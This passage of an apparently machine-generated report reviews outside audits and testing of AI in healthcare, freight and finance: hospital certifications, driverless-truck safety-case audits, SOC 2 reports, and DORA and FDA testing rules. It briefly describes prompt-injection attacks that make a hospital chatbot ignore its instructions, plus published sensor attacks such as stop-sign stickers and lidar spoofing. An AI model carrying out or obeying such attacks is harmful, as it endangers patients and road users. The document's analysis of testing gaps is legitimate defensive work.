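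Anderson answered that start-ups should join CHAI if they wanted a say in its standards, and that small rural health systems could become laboratories too. Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale. Anderson also told Axios, in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), that laboratories should have no commercial ties to the vendor whose model they were validating. That rule would stop a laboratory from favouring a business partner, but it would not resolve Yoo's worry that a laboratory might be hard on a rival, because a competitor could still assess the product of a start-up that joined CHAI.

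At the meeting, people suggested detailed disclosure of conflicts of interest, as is done in manufacturing, where some laboratories validate products they also make. Disclosure would at least let a hospital give less weight to a suspicious result, but it would be less help to a start-up that had already lost a sale because of such a result.

### Political opposition and the end of the plan

Two senior federal health officials were at first nonvoting members of CHAI's board. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers questioned the FDA in a letter about its role in the laboratories and the influence of companies such as Google and Microsoft. Both officials left the board the next month, one after taking on new duties and the other because the FDA saw no further need for the seat. A later letter questioned the health technology office's legal authority, as Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes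 from HHS on AI assurance labs* reported.

The harshest attack on CHAI came in October 2025, when Jim O'Neill, the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote that their department would not let it act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, O'Neill said nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors for analysis. He also called CHAI a potential "cartel". Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025), that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller healthcare providers. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards.

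By then, CHAI had already given up the plan. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed around the start of 2025, after a series of conversations rather than a single event (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*). The October attack came too late to have caused the collapse, though the earlier opposition may have contributed.

Anderson's explanation is that CHAI misjudged what hospitals wanted. It assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tools tested before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring the tools already in use. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The laboratories were also supposed to do monitoring, so CHAI could have kept them and changed their priorities.

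Instead, CHAI began to recommend companies that help hospitals manage their AI, which it called "assurance resource providers". Signal1, for example, sells software that tracks a hospital's AI tools and produces reports on them. This may help a hospital check itself, but it doesn't replace an outside test. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some companies had agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying membership fees. In February 2026, CHAI asked the recommended companies to stop describing themselves as certified.

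Reports conflict on whether CHAI ever certified a laboratory. In 2025, Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that CHAI had certified its first partnership for validating models. The company BeeKeeperAI would test heart-failure models on data from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse. That October, Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* put the number of certified laboratories at two, without naming them. But a later Fierce Healthcare investigation treats the laboratories as having been scrapped before either report appeared. Anderson told CHAI members in June 2025 that the laboratories were "not dead" and called the change one of "naming conventions".

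The BeeKeeperAI partnership did much of what CHAI had wanted a single laboratory to do, so the dispute is partly about terminology. It ran vendors' models on de-identified patient data in a secure computing environment. But it couldn't check how a model would perform at a particular hospital, and the national network never formed.

Smaller product-testing efforts continue. The American Heart Association has been working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory to test AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. Its narrow focus avoids some of the difficulty of testing very different kinds of AI in one place.

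### The Joint Commission's certification

CHAI's next large project, with the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, examined hospitals instead of products. The two published guidance in September 2025, and in May 2026 CHAI followed it with detailed playbooks on managing AI. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare.

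Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas:

- governance, meaning who decides about AI and by what rules;
- effective data management;
- reduction of risk and bias;
- monitoring and evaluation of safety, performance and responsible use;
- transparency, education and training.

The certification explicitly excludes validating individual AI products. A certified hospital may therefore use a tool that nobody outside its vendor has tested. Applicants don't need Joint Commission accreditation. The fee depends on the organisation's type and size, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

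The first certificate went to Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network with 18 hospitals and hundreds of other care sites. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced the award on 29 July. Certification took three weeks, though the network had been using its own AI rules for four years.

Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer, described the visit in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The surveyors used "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections. They picked a tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data behind the decision to use it and the risk rating. Then they asked staff whether and how they used it. An emergency nurse told them she treated the AI's output as one more piece of data, like a white blood cell count.

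This is a better check than reading policies. A policy may require nurses to question the AI's output, but a conversation on the ward can reveal that they never do. However, a surveyor who starts from an inventory won't easily find a tool that is missing from it, such as a chatbot that staff adopted without permission. Klein also had good reason to present the process favourably, and his account gives no pass mark or list of faults.

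The three weeks are also short for an organisation of this size. In the Singapore pilot in section 3, many teams spent two to four weeks testing a single application. In three weeks, the surveyors could check a sample of Hackensack Meridian's management, but they could not have tested all its AI tools even if the certification had required it.

### URAC accreditation

URAC, a nonprofit accreditor founded in 1990, offers a similar programme but accredits developers of medical AI as well as users, so it can examine a supplier directly. Both must meet standards for areas such as privacy, contracts and staff. Developers must also describe how they train and test their models and how they disclose the models' limits. Users must explain how they test tools in their own setting and check that the tools suit their patients.

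Much of the review relies on documents. Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* explains that URAC removes the applicant's name before an independent board reviews the application, so that size and reputation don't influence the decision. Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, said that "nobody can buy our accreditation". Removing the name prevents one kind of favouritism, but it doesn't help reviewers spot inaccurate documents.

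The first three accreditations, in August 2026, went to organisations that were not hospitals. According to Raths, in *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*, they were:

- Guidehealth, which uses AI to connect patients with care programmes;
- RediMinds, a technology and consulting firm;
- SandsRx, a specialist pharmacy.

The first two qualified as both developers and users, and SandsRx as a user.

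URAC's standards concern how an organisation manages AI. Accreditation does not certify that an AI system is safe or effective, as URAC states at the bottom of the programme's web page. Buyers could easily misread it, though, because URAC promotes the programme on the same page as a way to ensure that AI tools are "safe, ethical, effective… and ready for patient care".

Newer schemes also concentrate on management. In June, DirectTrust (2026), an alliance for health data exchange, launched an accreditation that covers governance, risk management and oversight. The first recipients were technology suppliers. In December, the American College of Radiology announced its own accreditation program, which will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027. *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) describes it as a review of governance, deployment and monitoring.

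### How much security testing do the schemes contain?

The published criteria contain ordinary computer security but no explicit requirement to attack an AI system.

| Scheme | What it examines | Closest thing to a security test |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI laboratories (abandoned) | Products | None among the five published areas of testing |
| Joint Commission certification | A hospital's management of AI | Regular security assessments and vulnerability scans, in the 2025 guidance |
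| URAC accreditation | Management of AI by a user or developer | A privacy and security risk assessment, a "technical analysis" and general testing standards |

The most detailed criteria are in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the guidance on which the Joint Commission and CHAI based the certification. Under this guidance, hospitals should encrypt patient data, limit access, review access logs and prepare for breaches. They should run regular security assessments and vulnerability scans, in which software searches for known weaknesses. They should also consider reserving the right to audit vendors' compliance with data-use agreements. The guidance doesn't mention red-teaming, penetration testing or prompt injection.

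The certification's requirements may be more specific than the guidance. The health lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026) reports that they cover processes to protect patient data from unauthorised access or theft. A hospital could meet that requirement with strong passwords and encryption and still have a chatbot that discloses records when a request is worded in a certain way.

URAC's standards are harder to judge because the full text costs $295. *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026), a presentation to state insurance legislators, lists headings from the standards, including testing before deployment and testing in the user's setting. None of these headings mentions penetration testing or red-teaming. An applicant could include adversarial tests under several of them, but the headings don't show that URAC requires such tests.

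Judging by their published plan, CHAI's laboratories would not have filled this gap. They would have tested accuracy, fairness and usability, which all concern ordinary use rather than attacks. A model could have done well on every measure and still followed instructions hidden in a patient's message.

At section 1's imaginary hospital, a Joint Commission surveyor who traced the chatbot might well discover that nobody reviewed changes to its instructions, but wouldn't try the red team's portal-message attack. A vulnerability scan would probably also miss the weakness that attack exploits, because the software may have no known flaw for the scan to detect.

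The schemes could close part of the gap with little extra work. When surveyors trace a tool, they could ask for its latest adversarial test, the exact configuration tested, and proof that someone repeated the successful attacks after the repair. They wouldn't need to carry out any attacks themselves. A hospital with no such test would have to explain why the tool didn't need one.

### Checking governance or testing products

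The best argument for checking how hospitals govern AI is that they have too many tools, which change too often, for outsiders to test them all. Mara Lederman of Signal1 told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals' processes break down as they go from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300. She sells software for this problem, but hospitals with that many tools can't rely on product tests alone. Even a good test's results can stop being valid when a vendor changes the model, so the Joint Commission, in its guidance, asks hospitals to set up ways to learn of such changes and recheck the tool.

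Governance also covers decisions that no product laboratory can make, because a laboratory can't know which records a particular hospital will connect to the chatbot or whether a night nurse will have time to read its drafts.

Even a well-managed hospital can't use information that nobody has collected. Its committee may ask a vendor every sensible question and still receive a confident, mistaken answer about how the product resists attack. Someone has to test the product, and most hospitals lack the specialists to do it.

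Cost makes this division of work especially important. Anderson said one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He didn't name the hospital or break down the figure, and CHAI now promotes governance tools, so this is weak evidence of what oversight normally costs. Still, if a rich hospital struggles to oversee a few models, a rural hospital can't use the same methods.

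The accreditors have responded by making their requirements flexible. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that the commission had considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but recognized that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. Griffin likewise doesn't expect a community health centre to have the same arrangements as a large teaching hospital.

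This is fair to small hospitals, but it makes a certificate less informative, because two certified hospitals may have very different defences. The hospital also has some say in what counts as AI that needs oversight. Walders gave the easy examples of a washing machine, which doesn't count, and a CT scanner, which probably does. A chatbot that only drafts appointment letters is a harder case, because it may have access to the same records as one that gives medical advice.

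Small hospitals would benefit more from sharing product tests than from lower paperwork standards. Suppose a thorough test of one product costs $300,000. If 100 hospitals each commissioned their own, they would spend $30 million in total, whereas each would pay $3,000 if they shared one. At CHAI's Las Vegas meeting, one participant guessed that hospitals were collectively spending hundreds of millions of dollars on separate work of this kind, with the quality of each evaluation limited by what one hospital could afford.

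Participants there suggested that ten large health systems could test products and publish the results for everyone else. Their patients might differ from those of a rural clinic, which matters a lot for a model that predicts disease but less for many security flaws. If hidden text can make a chatbot ignore its instructions in Boston, a clinic in Oklahoma that uses the same version should assume the same can happen there. The clinic would then need to check which records its own chatbot can reach and what it can do with them. An employee who handles IT alongside other duties could do this, perhaps with some help from the vendor.

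## What have audits of AI in freight and logistics covered?

Freight companies use AI to plan routes, assign loads, run warehouse robots and drive trucks. The best-documented outside audits in this sector concern driverless vehicles. These auditors look at particular products, unlike the hospital accreditors in section 5, but they mostly review the developer's argument that its vehicle is safe. None of the auditors described here reported attacking a vehicle or running new driving tests.

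Developers commission these audits voluntarily. Adam Campbell, head of safety at the self-driving truck company Gatik, said that the automotive and trucking industries certify themselves (Demaitre, 2025, *Gatik gets independent safety assessment from TUV SUD for autonomous logistics*). A bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of driverless trucks to establish a safety case, according to UL Standards & Engagement (section 7 covers the law).

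### How an auditor examines a safety case

A safety case begins with a broad claim, for example that a truck can safely carry freight between two cities without a driver. Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, explains that engineers divide this claim into smaller ones they can test, then collect evidence for each. One smaller claim might be that the truck can pull over safely when a sensor fails. The engineers would have to show that the truck detects the failure, can still steer and brake, and finds a suitable place to stop. Their evidence could include design analyses, simulations, track tests and records of real journeys.

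An auditor then has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro et al., 2025) separates two kinds of support. Procedural support means that the company has a written process for the task, and implementation support means it can show that people followed the process. In the sensor example, a test procedure would be procedural support, and dated test logs would be implementation support. Interviews and site visits can also show whether people follow a process, as in the Joint Commission's hospital visits. Assessors also score the status of each piece of evidence separately. The method comes from the robotaxi company Waymo and is mainly for a developer's internal decisions. The paper describes it as a starting point that is not conclusive on its own.

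Auditors cite UL 4600 more often than any other standard for driverless vehicles. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing and data integrity. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark for safety, so two companies could both conform to it even if their trucks crashed at different rates.

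*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide that one of the standard's main contributors last updated in 2021, explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence, while experts in the development team do the deeper technical assessment. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company.

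Methods for checking safety cases are less mature than methods for writing them. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) reports applying a three-stage method to several developers' safety cases. The method includes comparing a company's argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed. Wagner still describes systematic approaches to evaluation as underdeveloped, so two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same truck.

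### Edge Case's review of Aurora

Aurora Innovation began running driverless trucks commercially in April 2025. Its chief safety officer wrote in a company post, *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025), that Aurora had used its own safety case to decide the trucks were ready. In early 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case, a safety-engineering firm, to review that safety case. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* (Truck News, 2026) reported the result in June.

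The review took three months. According to Edge Case, its staff examined the structure of the whole safety case and a sample of the claims. They had broad access to Aurora's systems and teams and chose for themselves what to evaluate. They compared Aurora's work with four main yardsticks:

- the safety elements that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asks developers to address;
- UL 4600;
- ISO 26262, a standard for preventing dangerous failures in vehicle electronics;
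- guidance on judging whether evidence supports a claim, which the AVSC (2025), an industry consortium, had published the previous October.

Edge Case concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". That finding concerns Aurora's argument and evidence. In the same announcement, Edge Case went further, saying the review emphasised that the driving system was mature and ready for American highways. Judging readiness requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which UL 4600 leaves open. A truck can also fail in a situation that nobody thought to include in the safety case, even if the safety case is well maintained.

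Reviewing the whole safety case has advantages over testing one component. Aurora's safety cases include off-board systems, people, processes and company culture, so a reviewer of the full structure could notice a missing claim, such as one about remote staff. That would help to avoid the abstraction errors described in section 2. Under the process that Aurora describes, its own employees had also assessed the evidence for each claim before the outside review, so Edge Case could check their judgement as well as the evidence.

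Sampling is a reasonable way to check a large safety case, but its value depends on the size of the sample and who picks it. If 10 of a safety case's 500 claims have weak evidence, an auditor who picks 50 claims at random has about a 35% chance of missing all 10, and one who picks 150 has less than a 3% chance. If the company picks the claims, the auditor might never see a weak one. Edge Case avoided that problem by choosing its own sample, but it has not said how many claims it sampled, how it chose them, or whether any fell short.

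The full report does not appear to be public. Edge Case's announcement states the conclusion but includes no link to the report, list of exclusions or recommendations. Aurora publishes a long safety report that a reader could mistake for the audit, but Aurora (2025) describes it as the fourth edition of its voluntary self-assessment. The access Edge Case describes resembles what an auditor would need for moderate assurance on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but outsiders cannot grade the review without knowing what the auditors accepted without checking.

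The announcement names no software release or vehicle model, so it is also unclear which trucks the review covers. Within a month, Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora says it completes a safety case for each product release, so it may well have completed one for the new trucks. A customer relying on Edge Case's conclusion should ask whether the review covered them.

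### The link between auditor and auditee

Aurora chose and paid Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed the board seat in its announcement and said that Urmson does not help select specific projects, or review or influence the content of reports.

This safeguard deals with direct interference, but Edge Case's staff might still hesitate to embarrass a director's company, even if he never mentioned the review to them.

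In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman, an expert on driverless-vehicle safety, counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. He includes close personal relationships among the influences that can compromise a reviewer. Koopman himself has a past connection to Edge Case, where he was chief technology officer, according to Ansys's account of how UL 4600 came about.

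Nothing in the public record shows that the board seat changed the findings. But outsiders can't read the report, so they can't check its reasoning and have to rely on Edge Case's assurance (section 8 discusses remedies).

Both companies also helped write the standards used in the audit, Edge Case by working with UL on UL 4600 and Aurora by contributing to the AVSC guidance. This is common in a young industry, where few other people have the necessary knowledge, and it doesn't make the standards bad. But it means that "aligned with industry best practices" partly describes agreement among companies that already work together.

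In an earlier audit, before the driverless launch, the German testing company TÜV SÜD examined Aurora's safety management system, the policies and routines by which the company makes decisions about safety. According to Aurora, the auditors reviewed those policies and interviewed staff, including the chief executive. They concluded that the company was proactive, responsible and thorough. The audit could show whether an engineer's warning would reach someone with the power to act on it, but not how safely the trucks drove.

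### Gatik, Waymo and Torc

Gatik runs medium-sized trucks on short routes between warehouses and shops. In October 2024, it promised to undergo an outside audit before launching driverless operations. Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit* describes a plan for the auditors to recheck the results of track and road tests and confirm that staff had followed the test procedures. Edge Case supplied people to support Gatik's safety work, and TÜV SÜD provided the audit services.

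In April 2025, Gatik announced that it had passed two phases of TÜV SÜD's assessment, one on its safety case and one on functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions. TÜV SÜD's review included the conditions in which the trucks may operate, the hazard analysis, testing and safety culture. It found "substantial rigor and compliance" with TÜV SÜD's own framework. FreightWaves' *Third-party validation* reports that Gatik had earlier promised to share the findings publicly, but Demaitre's account lists no faults or required changes. Cybersecurity was a main subject in Gatik's assessment plan but not one of the two phases announced in April.

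In 2022, the Canadian grocer Loblaw, a Gatik customer, had outside experts spend three months assessing Gatik's safety and security. A customer has less reason than the developer to want a favourable result. FreightWaves doesn't report the findings, so other hauliers and shops can't learn much from the assessment.

Waymo carries passengers, but its audits are relevant to freight because driverless trucks also use remote staff. TÜV SÜD audited two of Waymo's programmes over several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors read the policies for making claims and managing evidence, then interviewed employees to check that those policies were applied. For the remote assistance programme, in which staff respond to a vehicle's request for advice about an unusual situation, they examined training and spent several days on site. Waymo reported that both programmes followed the relevant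 AVSC guidance.

Weeks after Waymo announced these results, a power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some vehicles stayed at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

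In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Not all of these involved dark traffic signals, and in over 96% of them the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its vehicles that an area has lost power.

The incident doesn't prove that TÜV SÜD made a mistake, because remote staff can be well trained and follow good procedures and still be too few for a citywide emergency. Waymo's summary of the audit doesn't mention a test of how the service would cope with a surge in requests for help, which a red team might run. An attacker who could make many trucks request help at once might cause a similar jam, and testers could try this safely with a simulated fleet.

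Torc has given an outside assessor more influence over its launch. It says third-party endorsement of its safety case is one of the conditions for operating without a driver, which it aims to do by 2027. Koopman sees a benefit in such a rule because it gives managers who want to launch on time a reason to satisfy the assessor. The rule works only if the assessor is free to withhold endorsement and the company can't drop the condition when a deadline approaches.

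Torc's assessor is also Edge Case. Torc (2025) announced that Edge Case would first assess the structure of the safety case and the criteria for sufficient evidence, and later the completed evidence. The collaboration was also meant to streamline the safety case. Steve Kenner, Torc's chief safety officer, said Edge Case would "help us with our driverless safety case", as quoted in FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case*.

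Early feedback can prevent expensive mistakes, but the assessor may then have to judge its own colleagues' advice. Koopman argues that an outside team can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but loses its independence if it does both. Torc is also a customer for Edge Case's Guardian software, which can generate and review safety documents, according to Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*. Torc and Edge Case describe the assessments as independent but don't say whether separate teams give the advice and carry out the assessments.

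The published accounts support the following comparison.

| Audit | New tests of the vehicle | Evidence | Company process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, by TÜV SÜD | None reported | Policies and interviews | Main subject |
| Aurora, by Edge Case | None reported | Sample of claims, within a review of the whole structure | Whether Aurora maintains the safety case |
| Gatik, by TÜV SÜD | None reported | Hazard analysis and testing, among other items | Safety culture and engineering methods |
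| Waymo, by TÜV SÜD | None reported | Checks that staff applied the policies | Main subject |
| Torc, by Edge Case | None announced | Criteria first, completed evidence later | Structure of the safety case |

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A safety case mostly addresses accidental hazards, such as a failed sensor or a pedestrian in an unexpected place. Safety and security overlap when an attacker can make a vehicle move or stop, but companies often commission separate audits for them. UL 4600 requires developers to address security but leaves the details to other standards.

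Outrider, whose driverless vehicles move trailers around the yards outside warehouses, has had audits of both safety and security. In July 2025, it announced that the German company TÜV SÜD had found its approach to functional safety in line with TÜV SÜD's framework (EHS Daily Advisor's *Outrider Builds First-in-Industry Safety System for Driverless Yard Operations* (2025)). That September, Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that Outrider had also received a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the auditor Prescient Security.

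SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for examining an organisation's internal controls. According to Verra, a nonprofit that has been through the same examination, it can cover five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor checks that the controls were well designed and that they worked over a period of time. Outrider's examination covered the previous year, and the company must repeat it annually, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider completes SOC 2 Type 2 audit for autonomous yard operations*. The result is an auditor's report on one company's controls, although press reports call it a certification.

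CCJ, a trucking magazine, reports that Outrider reviewed its cloud software, software interfaces, infrastructure and data policies. Outrider's controls protect information such as trailer locations and volumes. They include backups, threat detection and secure development methods for the obstacle detection and braking software. These controls matter to a warehouse because a thief could use trailer locations and an outage could stop the yard.

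The published accounts don't report any attempt to mislead the vehicle's sensors, send it false commands or take control of it through a stolen account. John Stein, Outrider's head of IT operations, described the division of work as "Security is about the cloud; safety is about the autonomous vehicle." But Outrider's marketing chief told CCJ that the company must also protect cloud access to the vehicle. An attacker who gained that access could create a physical danger, and it is unclear whether either audit tested such an attack from start to finish.

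SOC 2 reports also differ in scope. OSARO makes AI software for warehouse robots, and its audit covered only security and confidentiality, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *OSARO Achieves SOC 2 Type II Compliance, Prioritizing Customer Data Security* (2024). ConGlobal's *Strengthening the Security Behind Next-Gen Yard Automation* (2025) lists availability as well for software that tracks activity in freight yards and terminals. Neither list includes processing integrity, which comes closest to covering whether a system handles its data correctly. Even an audit of processing integrity would not measure how often a robot picks up the wrong item, or whether someone could trick it into doing so.

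### Attacks on sensors, robots and dispatch software

University researchers have published many attacks on the software that vehicles use to perceive the road. In the 2018 paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their image classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. In 2019, Cao and colleagues studied false laser signals that make a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, report an obstacle that isn't there. Their attack succeeded about 75% of the time against the perception software in Baidu's Apollo driving system, and they showed in simulation that such an attack could make a vehicle brake suddenly.

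These studies show that the attacks are possible, but the studies are old and did not test a complete commercial truck. Such a truck may compare several sensors, consult a map and ignore a sign that makes no sense on a motorway. Testers would need to try similar attacks on the whole vehicle, on a closed track or in simulation, to find out whether they still work. Torc already prepares for an accidental version of the problem, a billboard with a picture of a giant stop sign. A security tester would also test what happens when someone deliberately puts such a picture where it would do the most harm.

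Developers may run these tests privately. Torc lists cybersecurity protections in its safety case and has joined Auto-ISAC, a group of vehicle companies that share information about cyber threats. Membership can help Torc learn about new attacks, but it isn't a test of the trucks.

Much less has been published about the rest of logistics. Outrider's chief operating officer has described security and compliance for indoor warehouse automation as well established, but the SOC 2 announcements give customers little evidence of how the robots behave under attack. Detailed public red-team results are also hard to find for AI in port systems and in the routing and dispatch software that hauliers use. The lack of published results doesn't show that these systems are insecure or untested, since operators have little reason to publish their weaknesses. No freight company took part in the first round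 of Singapore's pilot, which might have produced a public case study.

Dispatch software deserves more attention because attacks on it can be hard to notice. A load sent to a false address may look like an ordinary delivery until the customer complains, whereas a truck braking for an imaginary obstacle is obvious at once. A haulier could test for such attacks with simulated services like those in section 3, once someone had adapted them to its own software.

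## Where does the law require outside auditors or testers?

The hospital schemes in section 5 and the truck audits in section 6 were voluntary, but laws on medical devices, vehicles, ports and finance all require some kind of security check. These laws mostly cover AI as part of a wider system, and some let the company examine itself. Of the rules compared here, only the EU's law for finance requires companies to undergo a full red-team exercise. The EU's AI Act covers AI specifically, but developers of AI for critical infrastructure will assess their own systems.

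The laws also differ in whom they bind. Device and vehicle laws, like most of the AI Act's rules on assessment, apply to the manufacturer or developer. The finance and port rules apply to the organisation that runs the systems, so audits and tests under them are more likely to reveal a flaw in how someone connected or configured a product.

### Compulsory red-teaming in finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation on how banks, insurers and other financial companies manage their computer risks. It requires the most important of them to undergo "threat-led penetration testing". This is red-teaming by section 1's definitions because the testers imitate a particular adversary and may deceive staff as well as attack software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

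Public authorities decide which companies to test. They start from a list that includes systemically important banks, the largest stock exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled over €150 billion in each of the previous two years. They can excuse a company on the list if its risks don't justify a test, and they can add others. A chosen company must repeat the test at least every three years unless its authority sets a different interval, according to Advisera's copy of the article, *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. Each test must cover several or all of the company's critical functions and be run on the live systems that support them.

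A test goes through five stages:

1. The company appoints a small control team, which manages the test and keeps it secret from other staff. Within six months of the authority's notice, it submits a document setting out the scope, which its board and the authority must approve.
2. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack this company and how. This typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team then picks at least three attack scenarios, of which no more than one may be based on an imagined future threat.
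3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further in.
4. The control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and within ten weeks the two sides replay the attack together.
5. Once the authority has checked both sides' reports, the company has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the root cause of each weakness, the people responsible for the repair and the risk of leaving it alone.

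If a company takes all the time allowed for paperwork and runs its tests for the minimum 12 weeks, the repair plan comes about 60 weeks after the notice.

The secrecy makes the result more realistic. The European Commission reasons that security staff who expect a test will be more alert than usual. Nurses at section 1's imaginary hospital might likewise read the chatbot's drafts more carefully if they knew about a test.

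The Commission acknowledges that testing live systems could crash them or lose data, so the control team must assess the risks in advance, and its head can suspend the test. Testers may not destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt critical functions or go beyond the test's scope. Afterwards they must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. A hospital that copied this model would need stricter limits, since a crash could delay treatment.

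### Who may test a bank

The bank chooses and pays its testers, but it can't hire anyone the authority considers unqualified. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two other members with two years each. The testers must also supply five references and carry insurance against their negligence. In exceptional circumstances, the bank can hire testers who don't meet all these conditions if it deals with the extra risk.

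A company may use its own employees as testers if the authority agrees. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the company or its group's IT provider for the past year. The company also needs a policy on the testers' conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence provider must still be from outside the company, so that employees can't build the whole exercise around threats they already know how to handle.

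Under DORA, a company must bring in external testers for every third test, and a mixed team counts as internal. With a test every three years, external testers might come only once in nine years. Large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use external testers.

The authority takes part in every phase. It approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and at the end it issues an attestation, a formal statement that the test met the requirements. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to bar officials who manage a test from supervising the same company while the test is under way, partly so that the company treats it as a chance to learn. The findings go to the company and its authorities, and testers may not disclose them without permission.

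### AI in a bank's red-team test

Neither the articles nor the recitals of the Commission's regulation mention AI. A test includes an AI system only if the system supports a critical function within the test's scope and gives the testers a useful route of attack. Testers could run three scenarios at a bank without sending a hidden instruction to its customer chatbot. The scenario based on a future threat would suit such an attack, but the rules don't require it.

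DORA also lets several companies that depend on the same technology supplier run a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. Pooled tests would help with AI models that many companies rent, because a single customer may have little power to demand a test. They resemble the shared testing suggested in section 5 for small hospitals, except that an authority oversees them.

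### Medical devices in the United States

At the end of 2022, the US Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers "cyber devices", broadly medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer applying to sell one must give the FDA information about the device's cybersecurity. This requirement took effect in March 2023, according to the testing firm AppSec Labs.

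The statute leaves most questions about testing to nonbinding FDA guidance, which explains how a manufacturer can satisfy the law. The current version, FDA (2026), defines a medical device system to include the hospital networks, other devices and update servers connected to the device. This scope is sensible, though a manufacturer can test only a typical hospital network, not each customer's.

Blue Goat Cyber (2026), another firm that sells these tests, counts ten kinds of test in the guidance, including penetration testing, abuse and misuse testing, fuzz testing (feeding software malformed input to see whether it breaks) and vulnerability chaining (combining several weaknesses into one attack). A penetration test report should state the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods and the results.

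The FDA asks how independent the testers were but doesn't always require outsiders. AppSec Labs reports that under the guidance, a manufacturer may in some cases need a third party to ensure enough independence from the device's developers. When a third party does the testing, the manufacturer should submit the original report. This prevents it from showing the FDA only a flattering summary, although it could still hire a lenient tester.

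The results go to the FDA, and a hospital that wants to read them has to ask the manufacturer. The guidance doesn't set a fixed expiry date for a test. An earlier 2023 edition recommended further testing after release at intervals that match the risk, such as yearly.

Section 524B covers AI as part of a device's software. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses AI more directly, listing threats such as data poisoning and model theft. Neither applies to software that isn't a medical device. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A program that checks scans for tumours is a device, but one that only schedules appointments is not, even if an attacker could use it to reach the same patient records.

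### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to get a certificate from a notified body before selling any medical device above the lowest risk class. A notified body is an assessor, usually a private company, that a national government has designated for this work. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls above the lowest class.

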